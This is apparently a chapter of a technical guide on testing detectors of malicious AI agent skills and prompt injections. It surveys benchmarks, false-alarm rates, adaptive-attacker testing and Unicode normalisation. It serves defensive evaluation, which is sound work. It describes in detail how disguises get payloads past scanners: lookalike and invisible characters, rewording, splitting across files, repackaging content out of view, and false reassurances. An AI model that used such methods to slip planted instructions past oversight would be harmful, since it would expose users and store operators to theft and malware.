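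*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of lookalike characters on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that many classifiers still use. The detector caught all the undisguised samples. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the samples. At 20% replacement it missed 41%, and replacing more had no further effect. The detector worked well on paraphrased text. Rewording replaces common pieces of text with other common pieces, while lookalikes produce pieces that are rare or absent in the model's training data.

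Detecting prompt injection is closer to screening apps than detecting AI-written text is. A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small language model trained to recognise such text, with thousands of altered examples in its training data. The researchers tested it on Russian requests.

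| Change to the requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |

The model still catches at least 86% of the harmful requests in every row, which is far better than the classifiers of 2018. Random capitals roughly triple the misses but raise false alarms twelvefold. The model may have learned to treat odd-looking text as a warning sign. Few honest developers write in random capitals, but some write headings or whole warnings in capitals, and a false alarm rate of 17.3% would be a serious problem if many apps did so.

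A builder who looked only at the F1 score would conclude that inserting symbols did not make detection worse. F1 was slightly higher for requests with inserted symbols (0.896) than for unaltered ones (0.889), although both error rates more than doubled. This is because F1 rises with the share of harmful requests in the test set. Judging by the error rates, about 43% of the requests with inserted symbols were harmful, compared with about 7% of the unaltered ones.

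Averages over whole texts can also hide the difference between altering the words that determine the label and altering the text around them. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test set for Chinese moderation, has separate versions that alter only those words, only the surrounding text, or both. A similar test for an app's instructions would disguise the payload in one version and the harmless part in another. If the verdict changes when only the harmless part is disguised, the detector was relying on something other than the payload.

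LLM judges are better than small classifiers at detecting undisguised prompt injections. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that five general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, caught 95% to 98% of these injections, with no false alarms in 100 harmless cases. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, caught 30% and flagged 9% of the harmless cases. An attacker would not need to disguise most injections to get past a detector like that, so a test of disguises should count only the attacks that the detector caught in their original form.

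### Disguises that leave the letters alone

*Same Attack, Different Judge* distinguishes disguises that change the surface of a request, such as translating it or burying it in harmless text, from disguises that change its argument. This distinction is useful for AI apps, but a package with several files can be disguised in more ways. The table shows the main classes of disguise, again with the lottery as the forbidden subject. It describes general tendencies, and a particular detector may do better or worse.

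| Class | Harmless example | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, lookalike and invisible characters | "lotery" | Word lists, classifiers | LLM judges |
| Rewording | "a draw in which ticket holders win money" | Word lists | LLM judges |
| Encoding or translation | Each letter written as a number | Word lists, classifiers | Dynamic analysis |
| Dilution | One sentence about lotteries in a long cookbook | Classifiers that average over the text | Word lists |
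| Splitting | Half of the word in each of two files | Detectors that check files separately | Dynamic analysis |
| Moving content out of view | The word appears only on a linked web page | All scanners | Dynamic analysis, if the page loads |
| Persuasive wording | "Our lawyers have approved this draw" | LLM judges | Word lists |

Rewording removes the listed terms, so a word list fails completely. A classifier is less affected, because other words in the text may still be typical of malicious apps. An LLM judge is affected least, because it can still recognise "the draw for ticket holders" as a lottery. Rewording is also unlikely to break the app, because the host model can recognise the lottery too.

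The effect of encoding is less predictable than that of misspelling. A capable judge may be able to read a simple encoding or a common foreign language. A more elaborate encoding may require a program to decode it, which the host agent can run but a judge that only reads text cannot. The attacker then has the advantage that misspelling failed to provide, because the host can recover content that the judge can't.

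Dilution, which surrounds a malicious payload with harmless text, can lower the score from a classifier that averages over all the words in a document. A 50-word payload makes up half of a 100-word app but 1% of a 5,000-word one. Dilution doesn't affect a word list, since one match counts the same in a text of any length. However, word lists produce more false alarms on longer texts, which are more likely to contain a listed word in a harmless context.

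Splitting an attack across a package works against any detector that judges the parts separately. One file might contain an instruction to read the user's calendar, and another an instruction to email a weekly report. Each instruction is ordinary on its own, so a detector that takes the highest score of any file will pass the skill. The files have to be read together to see that the report sends the calendar to a stranger. A detector that receives them all at once may notice this.

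### What an LLM judge can't work out

Content that a scanner never reads presents a problem that no improvement to its model can solve. Let *r*(*x*) be the part of app *x* that the scanner reads, so that its verdict is some function *g* of that part:

*D*(*x*) = *g*(*r*(*x*)).

If a malicious app *x* and a benign app *z* have identical readable parts, then *r*(*x*) = *r*(*z*), and the scanner must give both the same verdict. It will either miss *x* or raise a false alarm on *z*. A better model changes only *g*, so the scanner would still make one of these errors. The finance skill that VirusTotal's judge caught came close to this case, since little besides its download instructions could reveal that it was malicious. If thousands of honest skills gave the same kind of instructions, the judge could no longer flag such a skill without also flagging many honest ones.

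Content that a scanner doesn't read can be inside the package itself. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cloak and Detonate* that skill scanners judge the visible form of a package and leave some of it unread, while the host agent can act on all of it. A detector's builder can reduce this gap by listing everything the host can load and comparing it with what the scanner reads. If the host can load something the scanner doesn't read, the safest course is to hold the app for another kind of check rather than treat the unread content as harmless.

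A capable judge can correct misspellings from context, but persuasive wording can mislead it even when it reads everything. Such wording gives a false reason for what the app does, like the supposed setup step in the ClawHavoc skills. The judge has to decide whether that reason is plausible, which is difficult because many honest skills do require a download.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* offers some indirect evidence that judging intent is harder for these models than reading. The five language models that caught at least 95% of undisguised injections caught only 61% to 81% of undisguised phishing messages. With 100 cases per condition, each figure could be off by several points, but the gap is too large to be chance. An injection is often recognizable because it addresses the model. A good phishing message can be almost word for word what a real bank would send. It is phishing because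 of who sent it and where the link leads, and the text alone may not show either.

A word list flags "lottery" even if the app claims that a lawyer approved the draw. Such claims don't change its result, which is a reason to keep a word list alongside an LLM judge despite the list's many false alarms.

### Misspelled names that target people

Some publishers in AI app stores alter a well-known name to mislead users rather than detectors. A publisher who calls an app "Canva Pro", for example, hopes that users will take it for a product of the design company Canva. This is called squatting, and it has long been done with web addresses and mobile apps. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in six AI app stores.

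Researchers used 14 methods to generate variations of the names of the 1,000 most popular apps in the GPT Store, such as changing capitals, removing punctuation, adding a word or an emoji, and rearranging parts of the name. By their fullest count, 5,834 apps in a list of GPT Store apps matched one of the variations. Another 7,119 had exactly the same name as a popular app, which the store permits.

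Many of these matches are probably coincidences. "Prompt Engineer" accounted for 214 identical names, and many developers would choose that name independently. Rearranging the words in a name produced the most matches, 3,294, but two developers of homework helpers can easily choose the same few words in a different order. After Xie and colleagues removed very common names by hand, 654 of the 1,000 popular apps remained, and the number of apps imitating them fell to 2,871.

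An imitated name is also weak evidence of a malicious app. Xie and colleagues inspected 347 of the suspected imitations and found that 65, or 18.7%, broke the usage policies. Most of those produced sexual, violent or illegal material, and only one app in the sample led to an unknown website that might have been used for phishing. This rate is below the 28% that Hou and colleagues found under a similarly broad definition. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign in them that imitators are worse than other apps in this respect.

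Finding imitations requires almost the opposite of the methods discussed so far. Publishers change listed words to evade a word list, but to deceive users they have to keep an app's name close to a famous one. The operator therefore needs a list of names worth protecting, and treats similarity to one of them as evidence of imitation.

Comparing app names by their letters alone works poorly. A common formula counts the single-letter edits needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1. It gives "Canva" and "Canva Pro" a similarity of 1 − 4/9, or 56%, but "Canva" and "Canada" get 1 − 2/6, or 67%, even though "Canva Pro" is more likely to mislead a user. Generating likely variations of a name, as Xie and colleagues did, handles added words better. In their trial on ten popular apps, that method found more imitations than any other.

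## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

A tester can measure how well a detector withstands disguise by comparing its verdicts on the same malicious apps before and after altering them. The result depends heavily on how the tester chooses the alterations, and a weak method can make a detector look more robust than it is. Ji and colleagues tried an evasion method from earlier research on malicious skills that eight scanners had flagged, and it did not reduce the number of warnings from any scanner. They then used their own program, which rescanned each skill after every change and kept only changes that reduced the number of warnings. This program got more than 80% of the flagged skills past most of the rule-based scanners.

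The program behaves like an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the disguise in response. A publisher trying to get a malicious app into a store has good reason to do the same. A test should therefore include an adaptive attacker, and its results apply only to attackers no more capable than that one.

### Setting the attacker's limits

Before collecting any apps, the tester should write down what the attacker knows and may change. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to dismiss a successful disguise as unrealistic. Ji and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the scanner's rules, prompts and lists of exceptions, but had no access to the user's computer. The attacker could influence the outcome only through the package submitted to the store.

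For many scanners, it is realistic to assume that the attacker can read the code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied four scanners that public skill stores run and whose code anyone can download. For a private detector, the tester might let the attacker submit each app 20 times and see only the verdicts. Testing the same detector both ways is useful because the difference between the results shows how much of its protection comes from secrecy and would disappear if the code leaked.

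The limits on the attacker should also cover the app's purpose. A publisher can change the instructions, scripts and arrangement of files, but the app still has to look useful enough for people to install it.

### Collecting malicious apps that do harm

A test of disguises needs apps that really do harm, because a detector that passes a harmless app has made no mistake. A "malicious" label doesn't guarantee that an app is harmful. Yang and colleagues re-examined two collections of public-store skills that other researchers had labelled malicious, and counted a skill as malicious only if it showed an intent to compromise the user. After removing duplicates, they confirmed 95 of 157 skills in one collection and 148 of 193 in the other. Most of the rest were harmless, merely careless or impossible to judge.

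A scanner's verdict still needs checking even when other scanners agree with it. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners' verdicts on skills from the skills.sh registry. At least two scanners flagged 2,370 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33.

The best evidence of harm comes from running the app in a sandbox. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. A language model wrote malicious skills for 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and payload placement, and listed the expected effects of each skill, such as a connection to a particular address. A host agent used each skill inside an isolated container while monitoring tools recorded its network connections, its file changes and the programs it ran. A skill entered the benchmark if the records contained an expected effect or if a second language model judged, with at least 70% confidence,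 that the behaviour had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers checked 300 of these by hand and agreed with every label.

The 1,300 skills that attack through written instructions alone are an exception to this rule. For these, the judge read the agent's reply and accepted the skill if the agent had either followed the malicious instruction or recognised and refused it. A refusal is reasonable evidence that the text is malicious, but the skill did no harm in that run. Tests that use MalSkillBench to measure bypasses should therefore keep only the skills whose instructions the agent followed.

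The yield was also lower when the malicious instruction was in a covert form. About 90% of candidates passed when the whole skill served as cover for the instruction, but only 62.5% did when the instruction was in a comment, in invisible characters or in another covert form. A host agent can have trouble acting on an instruction that is hard for a reviewer to notice.

### What the public benchmarks leave out

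MalSkillBench also contains 703 malicious skills from public sources and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. Most of the 703 are similar. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.3% use the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent is told to install. Yang and colleagues reduced the 703 to 193 by removing duplicates.

This lack of variety can change how detectors rank. VirusTotal flagged 87.9% of the 703 real skills but only 21.6% of the malicious skills in the whole benchmark. It did well on the real skills because by far the largest group delivered malware, and it flagged 99.3% of that group. It flagged only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials. Testers therefore need to report recall separately for each kind of attack and count a family of near-copies as one case or a few.

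SkillTrustBench, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, has similar gaps. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), its makers distilled 62,652 marketplace skills into 5,520 cases covering nine categories of threat. *SKILLLITE* (2026) counts 2,863 malicious, 1,643 benign and 1,014 suspicious cases. Very few of the malicious skills are distinct real attacks. Yang and colleagues found that 37 came from public stores, and only two of those remained after they removed duplicates within and between the collections they were studying. They also left out the suspicious skills, as tests that sort skills only into malicious and benign usually do, although a store has to decide how to handle those too.

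HarmfulSkillBench contains only harmful skills, so it can measure recall but not false alarms. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on it. Cisco's Skill Scanner, with its language model switched on, flagged 97% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench but only 5% of those in HarmfulSkillBench. No disguise was involved, and the two benchmarks probably define "harmful" quite differently.

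SkillJect is smaller and more specialised, with 150 skills into which researchers inserted prompt injections. Ji and colleagues used it with 50 benign skills and left out attacks that rely on deceiving a person. SkillJect is a reasonable test of whether a detector finds instructions aimed at the host agent, but it can't represent campaigns like ClawHavoc, in which attackers persuaded users to install malware themselves.

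None of these collections was designed mainly to measure disguise, but SkillGuard-Bench is closer. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists it as a set of 581 packages that includes rewritten versions with the same meaning, so a tester can check whether rewriting changes a detector's verdict. A fixed set of rewrites doesn't change in response to a new defence, so it is only a starting point for an adaptive test.

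### Choosing benign apps

Many detectors that recognise most malicious skills also flag a large share of genuine ones. Guo and colleagues measured these false alarms on the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's screening.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Popular skills flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with LLM | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with LLM | 92.7% | 36.6% |
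| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The last figure makes VirusTotal look better than it should, because ClawHub's screening includes VirusTotal, and skills it would have flagged were less likely to enter the benign set. Some of the other "false alarms" may be malicious skills that the screening missed. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public collections and excluded benign labels based only on a clean scan or a marketplace's approval. This removed all 4,000 of these ClawHub skills from its main benign set.

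False alarms are also common across a whole marketplace. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published audit reports and found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector had recommended against installing 45.8% of about 84,500 skills. Even if 12% of the skills were malicious, the highest estimate for ClawHub, and SkillSpector had caught every one, nearly three-quarters of the skills it recommended against would not have been malicious. Some of the non-malicious skills may have had real security flaws, however, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes SkillSpector's findings as advisory signals that do not block installation by themselves.

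Much lower false-alarm rates are possible. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries. Two of its developers reviewed the flagged skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of about 65%. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned. But nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed, and a detector can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer skills.

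A test should include the kinds of benign apps that cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 mistaken findings from five scanners. More than a third concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings, usually for an ordinary reason. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls for the user because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports the same problem in a library of research tools. Of 11 skills with a critical warning, eight openly declared that they needed a credential.

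Other false alarms came from installation commands, firm instructions such as "do not ask the user for permission to proceed", and words that resembled an attack. *SkillGate* (2026) found that two rule-based scanners reacted to security vocabulary in harmless documentation. A benign set should therefore include tools that log in to services, install software, teach security or test a company's own defences. Some of these can be hard to label. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts offensive security tools in a separate class because whether they count as malicious depends on the context. This is better than forcing them into either group, where an arbitrary label would affect the error rates.

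Only 20 of the mistaken findings concerned hidden or obscured content, and four of those involved invisible characters without a payload. A scanner that treats every unusual character as suspicious could produce many more false alarms. The benign set therefore needs apps in several scripts, including languages such as Persian that use invisible characters in normal spelling, and apps with emoji, mathematical symbols and text in capitals. Otherwise testers can't tell whether a new defence blocks honest developers who write in those languages.

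### Testing on unfamiliar apps

A detector may recognise the habits of a benchmark's makers instead of malicious behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested for this with a classifier that used weighted word counts. When they split the merged collection at random into training and test sets, it flagged 9.4% of benign skills. When they tested it on three sources left out of its training data, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar skills as malicious.

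Synthetic benign skills can cause equally large errors in the other direction. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that a scanner called SkillFortify flagged none of 270 benign skills. Its developer had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious and acknowledged that real ones would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues later ran the scanner at the same warning threshold on 455 benign skills from another source, and it flagged 272 (about 60%).

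Trained detectors can also fail on synthetic skills that look odd. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that gave every benign skill in one collection a maliciousness score of at least 0.998 out of 1. Those skills were a few lines long, and each contained a comment marking it as part of a benchmark.

The same scanner can have very different false positive rates in different studies. The rule-based modes of Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of benign skills in Wang and colleagues' study, 9.6% in MalSkillBench, 12% in Yang and colleagues' test, and 30% or more in SkillTrustBench. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner flagged 33 of 60 benign skills, or 55%. The studies used different thresholds and different skills, so a store operator can't treat any of these numbers as the scanner's true rate and should measure it on a labelled sample of the store's own submissions.

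### Disguising the apps

The tester next disguises every malicious app, using one class of disguise at a time and then likely combinations. Testing the classes separately shows which one defeats the detector. An attacker needs only one class that works, and an average over all of them would hide a complete failure on a single class.

Benign apps should go through the same changes. Ji and colleagues did this with the SkillJect collection, using two broad kinds of disguise. Rewriting changes the visible form of the payload in place. Repackaging moves the payload out of the part the scanner examines, and the host agent restores it when running the skill. They also disguised the 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench that they could run in their sandbox. The table shows the share of skills that each of two detectors flagged. The LLM judge is an agent that was given each skill and asked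 whether it was malicious.

| Detector | Skills | Undisguised | Rewritten | Repackaged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco, rules only | SkillJect, malicious | 64% | 5% | 24% |
| Cisco, rules only | SkillJect, benign | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Cisco, rules only | Real, malicious | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| LLM judge | SkillJect, malicious | 55% | 52% | 79% |
| LLM judge | SkillJect, benign | 0% | 4% | 38% |
| LLM judge | Real, malicious | 84% | 79% | 57% |

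The judge also flagged 38% of repackaged benign skills, so it was partly reacting to the packaging. Without the results for benign skills, repackaging would seem to have made SkillJect's malicious skills easier for the judge to recognise. A store might accept a judge that reacts to packaging if honest developers rarely package skills this way, but the operator should know about this behaviour when deciding.

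The judge's results were stable on rewritten skills, but Ji and colleagues had tuned the rewriting against Cisco's scanner, not the judge. The results fit the earlier finding that language models can often read altered text, though they don't show how the judge would perform against an attacker who had tuned the rewriting to fool it.

### Checking that the harm survives

Ji and colleagues required each disguised skill to keep certain essential fragments of its payload, such as the address where it sent stolen data. This check is quick and useful, but a skill can contain all of these fragments and still fail to work.

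They therefore also checked whether their disguises stopped skills from working in two production agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents attempted 87 ordinary tasks using undisguised, rewritten and repackaged skills.

| Agent | Undisguised | Rewritten | Repackaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 52.6% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 51.7% | 62.0% | 55.9% |

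The success rates did not fall, and Ji and colleagues attributed all the differences to chance. They rightly claimed only that there was no detectable loss of function. If a rise of ten percentage points could be due to chance, the test could also have missed a fall of several points.

The larger limitation is that the tests used useful tasks rather than attacks, so the results show that the disguises generally leave a skill usable, but not that any particular theft still takes place. The second half of the study offers better evidence on that point, since a runtime detector still observed harmful behaviour in 84% to 90% of the disguised real skills.

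For every disguised app that passes the detector, a tester should run the app several times with the same host agent and tasks that confirmed the original app was harmful. If a payload works in a third of runs, the chance of seeing no harm is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, in five runs and less than 2% in ten. The container should hold only fake credentials and have no route to real systems.

### Counting bypasses

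The bypass rate covers only malicious apps that the detector flagged before disguise. If *n* is the number of those apps, and *k* is the number that pass afterwards with the harm intact, then

bypass rate = *k*/*n*.

Suppose a detector flags 160 of 200 malicious apps. After those 160 are disguised, 100 get past the detector, but only 80 of those still do harm. The bypass rate is 80/160, or 50%. A tester who didn't run the apps would count all 100 and report 100/160, or 62.5%.

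The bypass rate separates the effect of the disguise from the detector's ordinary misses, so the report should give it alongside recall. Yang and colleagues found that ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged only 7.4% of malicious skills. Even if no disguise worked on those few, the scanner would provide little protection. When the disguise breaks nothing and the apps missed at first are still missed, recall *r* and bypass rate *b* are related by

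recall after disguise = *r*(1 − *b*).

A test must use the same definition of a flag before and after the skills are disguised, and that definition should match the store's actual blocking rule. Ji and colleagues found that Cisco's rules flagged 99% of the undisguised real skills. Guo and colleagues, who supplied those skills, reported a recall between 15% and 23% for the same scanner on the full set of 703. Most likely, one team counted minor warnings as flags and the other did not.

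LLM judges need an additional control, because their verdicts can change even when the app doesn't. Yang and colleagues ran each of four LLM-based detectors three times on the same skills. In one collection of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector on 57.4%. The overall F1 scores barely changed, because verdict changes in one direction largely cancelled those in the other.

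If a judge flags an undisguised app in 80% of runs, the app has a 20% chance of passing each time it is submitted. An attacker who can submit it three times has a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). The tester should therefore resubmit the undisguised apps as often as the disguised ones and compare the two pass rates.

Recording the detector's warnings as well as its verdict also helps. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, LLM-based detectors often noticed the payload in skills they passed, but rated it as minor or dismissed it during review. This explained 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. Improving a detector's ability to read altered text won't help against a disguise that works by making the payload seem harmless.

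### How strong the main evidence is

Ji and colleagues made the largest measurement of bypass rates, using 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub. They ran six static or hybrid scanners on the full set and two language-model scanners on 100 skills. Rewriting got over 80% of flagged skills past five of the six static or hybrid scanners and 67.7% past the sixth. Repackaging got more than 90% past all eight scanners, including at least 96% past each of the static or hybrid ones.

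For the scanners without a language model, a skill counted as passing only if no warning above the informational level remained. Many stores would let a skill through with minor warnings, so in this respect the test was harder for the attacker than real screening would be.

The choice of skills limits what we can conclude from the figures. Ji and colleagues selected them by comparing the archive with published intelligence lists of malicious publishers, names and files, so existing detectors already flagged every one. This makes sense for measuring bypasses, which requires skills that were flagged before they were disguised. But the labels are partly circular, since other detection tools helped to produce them. We can't use the sample to estimate how many unknown attacks the scanners would miss. It may also contain harmless skills that match a suspicious name, and a scanner that passes one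 of those after disguise is correct. Ji and colleagues recognised the problem and used other collections to measure recall and false alarms.

The LLM-based results also come from very few skills. If 90 of 100 flagged skills pass, the observed rate *p* is 0.90, but the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

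For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *n* = 100, the expression becomes (0.919 ± 0.062)/1.038, or about 83% to 94%. The same rate among 1,613 skills would give a range of about 88% to 91%.

The range for one of the two scanners must be wider, because it produced only 44 serious warnings before rewriting and so can't have flagged more than 44 of the 100 skills. The reported bypass rate was 96%, and with 44 skills the range is about 86% to 99%. For the other scanner, rewriting removed less than half of the serious warnings. The evidence that rewriting defeats scanners that use a language model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it defeats rules.

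These intervals assume that the skills are independent. If a campaign publishes 50 copies of one skill, a disguise that works on the first will probably work on the rest, so the 50 results provide little more information than one. Given how many duplicates Yang and colleagues found in a similar collection, the effective sample size of the full set may be much smaller than 1,613. A tester can calculate the bypass rate for each family of similar skills and average those rates.

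Even with this much uncertainty, the rule-based scanners are inadequate, because a bypass rate of 70% would be as unacceptable to most stores as one of 90%. A precise estimate matters more for benign apps, where a small difference in the false positive rate can mean thousands of wrongly blocked developers. One false alarm among SkillJect's 50 benign skills gives a rate of 2%, but the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% would take nearly 1,300 benign skills, even if the detector flagged none of them.

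### Letting the attacker respond

After a developer improves a detector, attackers can adapt again, but many evaluations stop before they do. Yang and colleagues used their analysis of errors to rewrite the prompt of Skill Vetter, an LLM-based detector. They then tested it with GPT-5.4 on skills from MalSkillBench that they had not used to write the prompt. False alarms on 150 benign skills fell from about 66 to 9, and the detector also missed fewer malicious ones. But nobody had altered those skills to defeat the new prompt, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement would last against publishers who knew about the new prompt.

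In the second round, the attacker should know about the change and be free to use a different class of disguise. Suppose the developer adds spelling correction. Repeating the old misspellings will show whether the correction works as intended, but the test should also let the attacker reword the payload or choose misspellings that the corrector turns into harmless words.

Results from other people's disguises are a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who adapts, because a detector's success against one version of a known disguise is weak evidence about the next version. The earlier evasion method that had no success in the tests by Ji and colleagues did far better when Li, Ying and colleagues applied their own version of it to different skills. Four of the seven scanner configurations they compared caught none of the altered skills. Since both the skills and the implementation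 differed, it is hard to tell which accounts for the change.

The tester should set a fixed limit on the attacker's effort in each round, such as the number of submissions per app or hours of work, and report the bypass rate at several points up to that limit. A defence that raises the number of submissions an attacker needs from two to 200 is useful if the store limits submissions, even if the attacker eventually succeeds. The rounds can stop when neither side makes further progress within the limit.

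The developer also learns about the test apps in each round and can end up fitting the detector to them. The final measurement therefore needs malicious and benign apps that were not used in earlier rounds, preferably from a different source. The attacker should still be allowed to adapt to the finished detector on these apps, but the developer should make no further changes.

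## Preparing the text so that the detector sees what the AI will read

A scanner can undo many character-level disguises before it classifies an app. It has to collect everything the host agent could load, then convert the text to a standard form so that "lottery" is always the same seven characters. This preparation doesn't counter rewording or false reassurance. If done carelessly, it can also garble harmless apps, or remove a payload from the copy the detector checks while leaving it in the copy users install.

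### Reading the whole package

Preparation should start with a list of every file in the package, including hidden files, images, the contents of archives and files that the instructions never mention, because a script may open those too. For each file, the scanner should record which tool read it and how much of it the tool covered. Otherwise, a file that the scanner couldn't open looks the same as a harmless one, since neither produces a warning.

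Images belong on the list because many host agents can read them. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put malicious instructions in the teaching images of agent skills but not in the text. Five public scanners, in their default settings, flagged at most four of the 36 altered skills (11.1%). Most of their warnings concerned content that was also in the clean versions. A developer can close this gap with character recognition or a judge that accepts images, but either takes more computation than reading text.

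Some detectors deliberately cover only part of a package. *SkillScreen* scores a skill's Markdown text and leaves behaviour that exists only in bundled code to a separate analysis. This is sound as long as the store requires a skill to pass both analyses before approving it.

No tool can read a password-protected archive, and few can extract much from a compiled program. The operator can refuse unreadable files that the app has no evident need for, and send the rest to a reviewer or a sandbox. Content that appears only at run time has to be checked there too. These measures burden honest developers who ship compiled tools, so the operator should count such files in the existing marketplace before choosing a rule.

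### Splitting long files

Most classifiers and language models accept a limited amount of text, and the software around them may cut off the rest without warning. In VirusTotal's October count, the most common way of hiding text was to put it after a long run of blank lines. Collapsing these to a single line is easy, but ordinary prose can also exceed the limit.

The scanner should therefore split a long file into overlapping pieces and check them all. If the file has *N* tokens (the pieces that a tokeniser produces), the detector accepts *W* and neighbouring pieces share *v*, the number of pieces is

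(*N* − *v*)/(*W* − *v*), rounded up.

A file of 50,000 tokens must be split into seven pieces if the detector accepts 8,000 tokens at a time and consecutive pieces overlap by 1,000. Any passage of up to 1,000 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece, and the detector processes about 12% more text than the file contains.

Splitting a file into more pieces raises the chance of a false alarm. If the detector flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.995⁷, or about 3.4%, of harmless files split into seven pieces. The developer can compensate with a stricter threshold for flagging each piece. Checking pieces separately also misses an attack split between distant passages, so a final check should receive the suspicious passages from all pieces and all files together.

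Some evidence suggests that selecting passages for the judge helps even when the whole skill fits into its input. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, a judge that read each skill in full found 81 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while a judge that read only passages selected by an earlier step found 109 of them. Of the 50 skills that only the second approach found, 45 were disguised.

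By these numbers, the full reading found 22 skills that the selected passages missed, and each of the 131 skills was found by at least one of the two approaches. The set therefore probably leaves out skills that both missed, which would mean that 62% and 83% overstate recall. A store should use both approaches if it has the resources.

### One word through five steps

Suppose a publisher stores the word "lottery" with five changes. The "y" is written as "%79", its code in web addresses. The "l" is a wide form meant for East Asian text, the "o" is a Cyrillic letter followed by an invisible zero-width space (shown here as a dot), and one "t" is missing. Few real disguises would combine so many changes, but using them all here shows what each step repairs.

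| Step | Result | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | ｌо·ter%79 | Everything |
| Decode | ｌо·tery | Wide "l", Cyrillic "о", invisible space, missing "t" |
| Apply NFKC | lо·tery | Cyrillic "о", invisible space, missing "t" |
| Remove the invisible character | lоtery | Cyrillic "о", missing "t" |
| Map lookalikes | lotery | Missing "t" |
| Correct spelling | lottery | Nothing |

The order matters because decoding can reveal more unusual characters, and a spelling corrector works best on familiar letters. The developer should also run the whole sequence a second time. If the text changes again, the first pass left something unrepaired.

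Decoding reverses the standard ways of writing text as other text. The rule-based filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of the text that agents exchange with outside tools, handles seven of these encodings, including Base64 and the codes used in web pages. Attackers can also apply one encoding on top of another, so *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) recommends running the decoders until the text stops changing and scanning the result at every level, although the researchers had not tested this on layered encodings.

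The scanner should limit the depth and size of repeated decoding and treat any file that reaches a limit as unread. Legitimate skills contain encoded icons and long random keys, which turn into gibberish when the scanner uses the wrong decoder. It can avoid most of the resulting false alarms by keeping a decoded version only if it is readable text or a recognisable file, and it should always keep the original.

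### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, often allows more than one way to store what readers regard as the same character. "Ç" can be a single character, or a "C" followed by a combining cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines procedures for choosing one version. One form, NFC, splits such characters into their parts, puts the accents into a fixed order and recombines them wherever a single character exists. It merges only sequences that should always look and behave the same.

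NFKC does this too, but also replaces characters that differ in style, such as wide letters, ligatures, circled numbers and superscripts. This repairs the wide "l" in the example. It can also change the meaning of a text, turning "1¼ cups" in a recipe into "11/4 cups" and 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and elsewhere recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers. A scanner can still use it on a working copy that nobody will run or read.

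Neither form changes text made up entirely of ASCII characters, which are the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so most English-language scripts stay the same. Unicode normalisation also adds little processing time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested several defences for systems that feed web pages to a language model, and normalisation added less than 0.5%.

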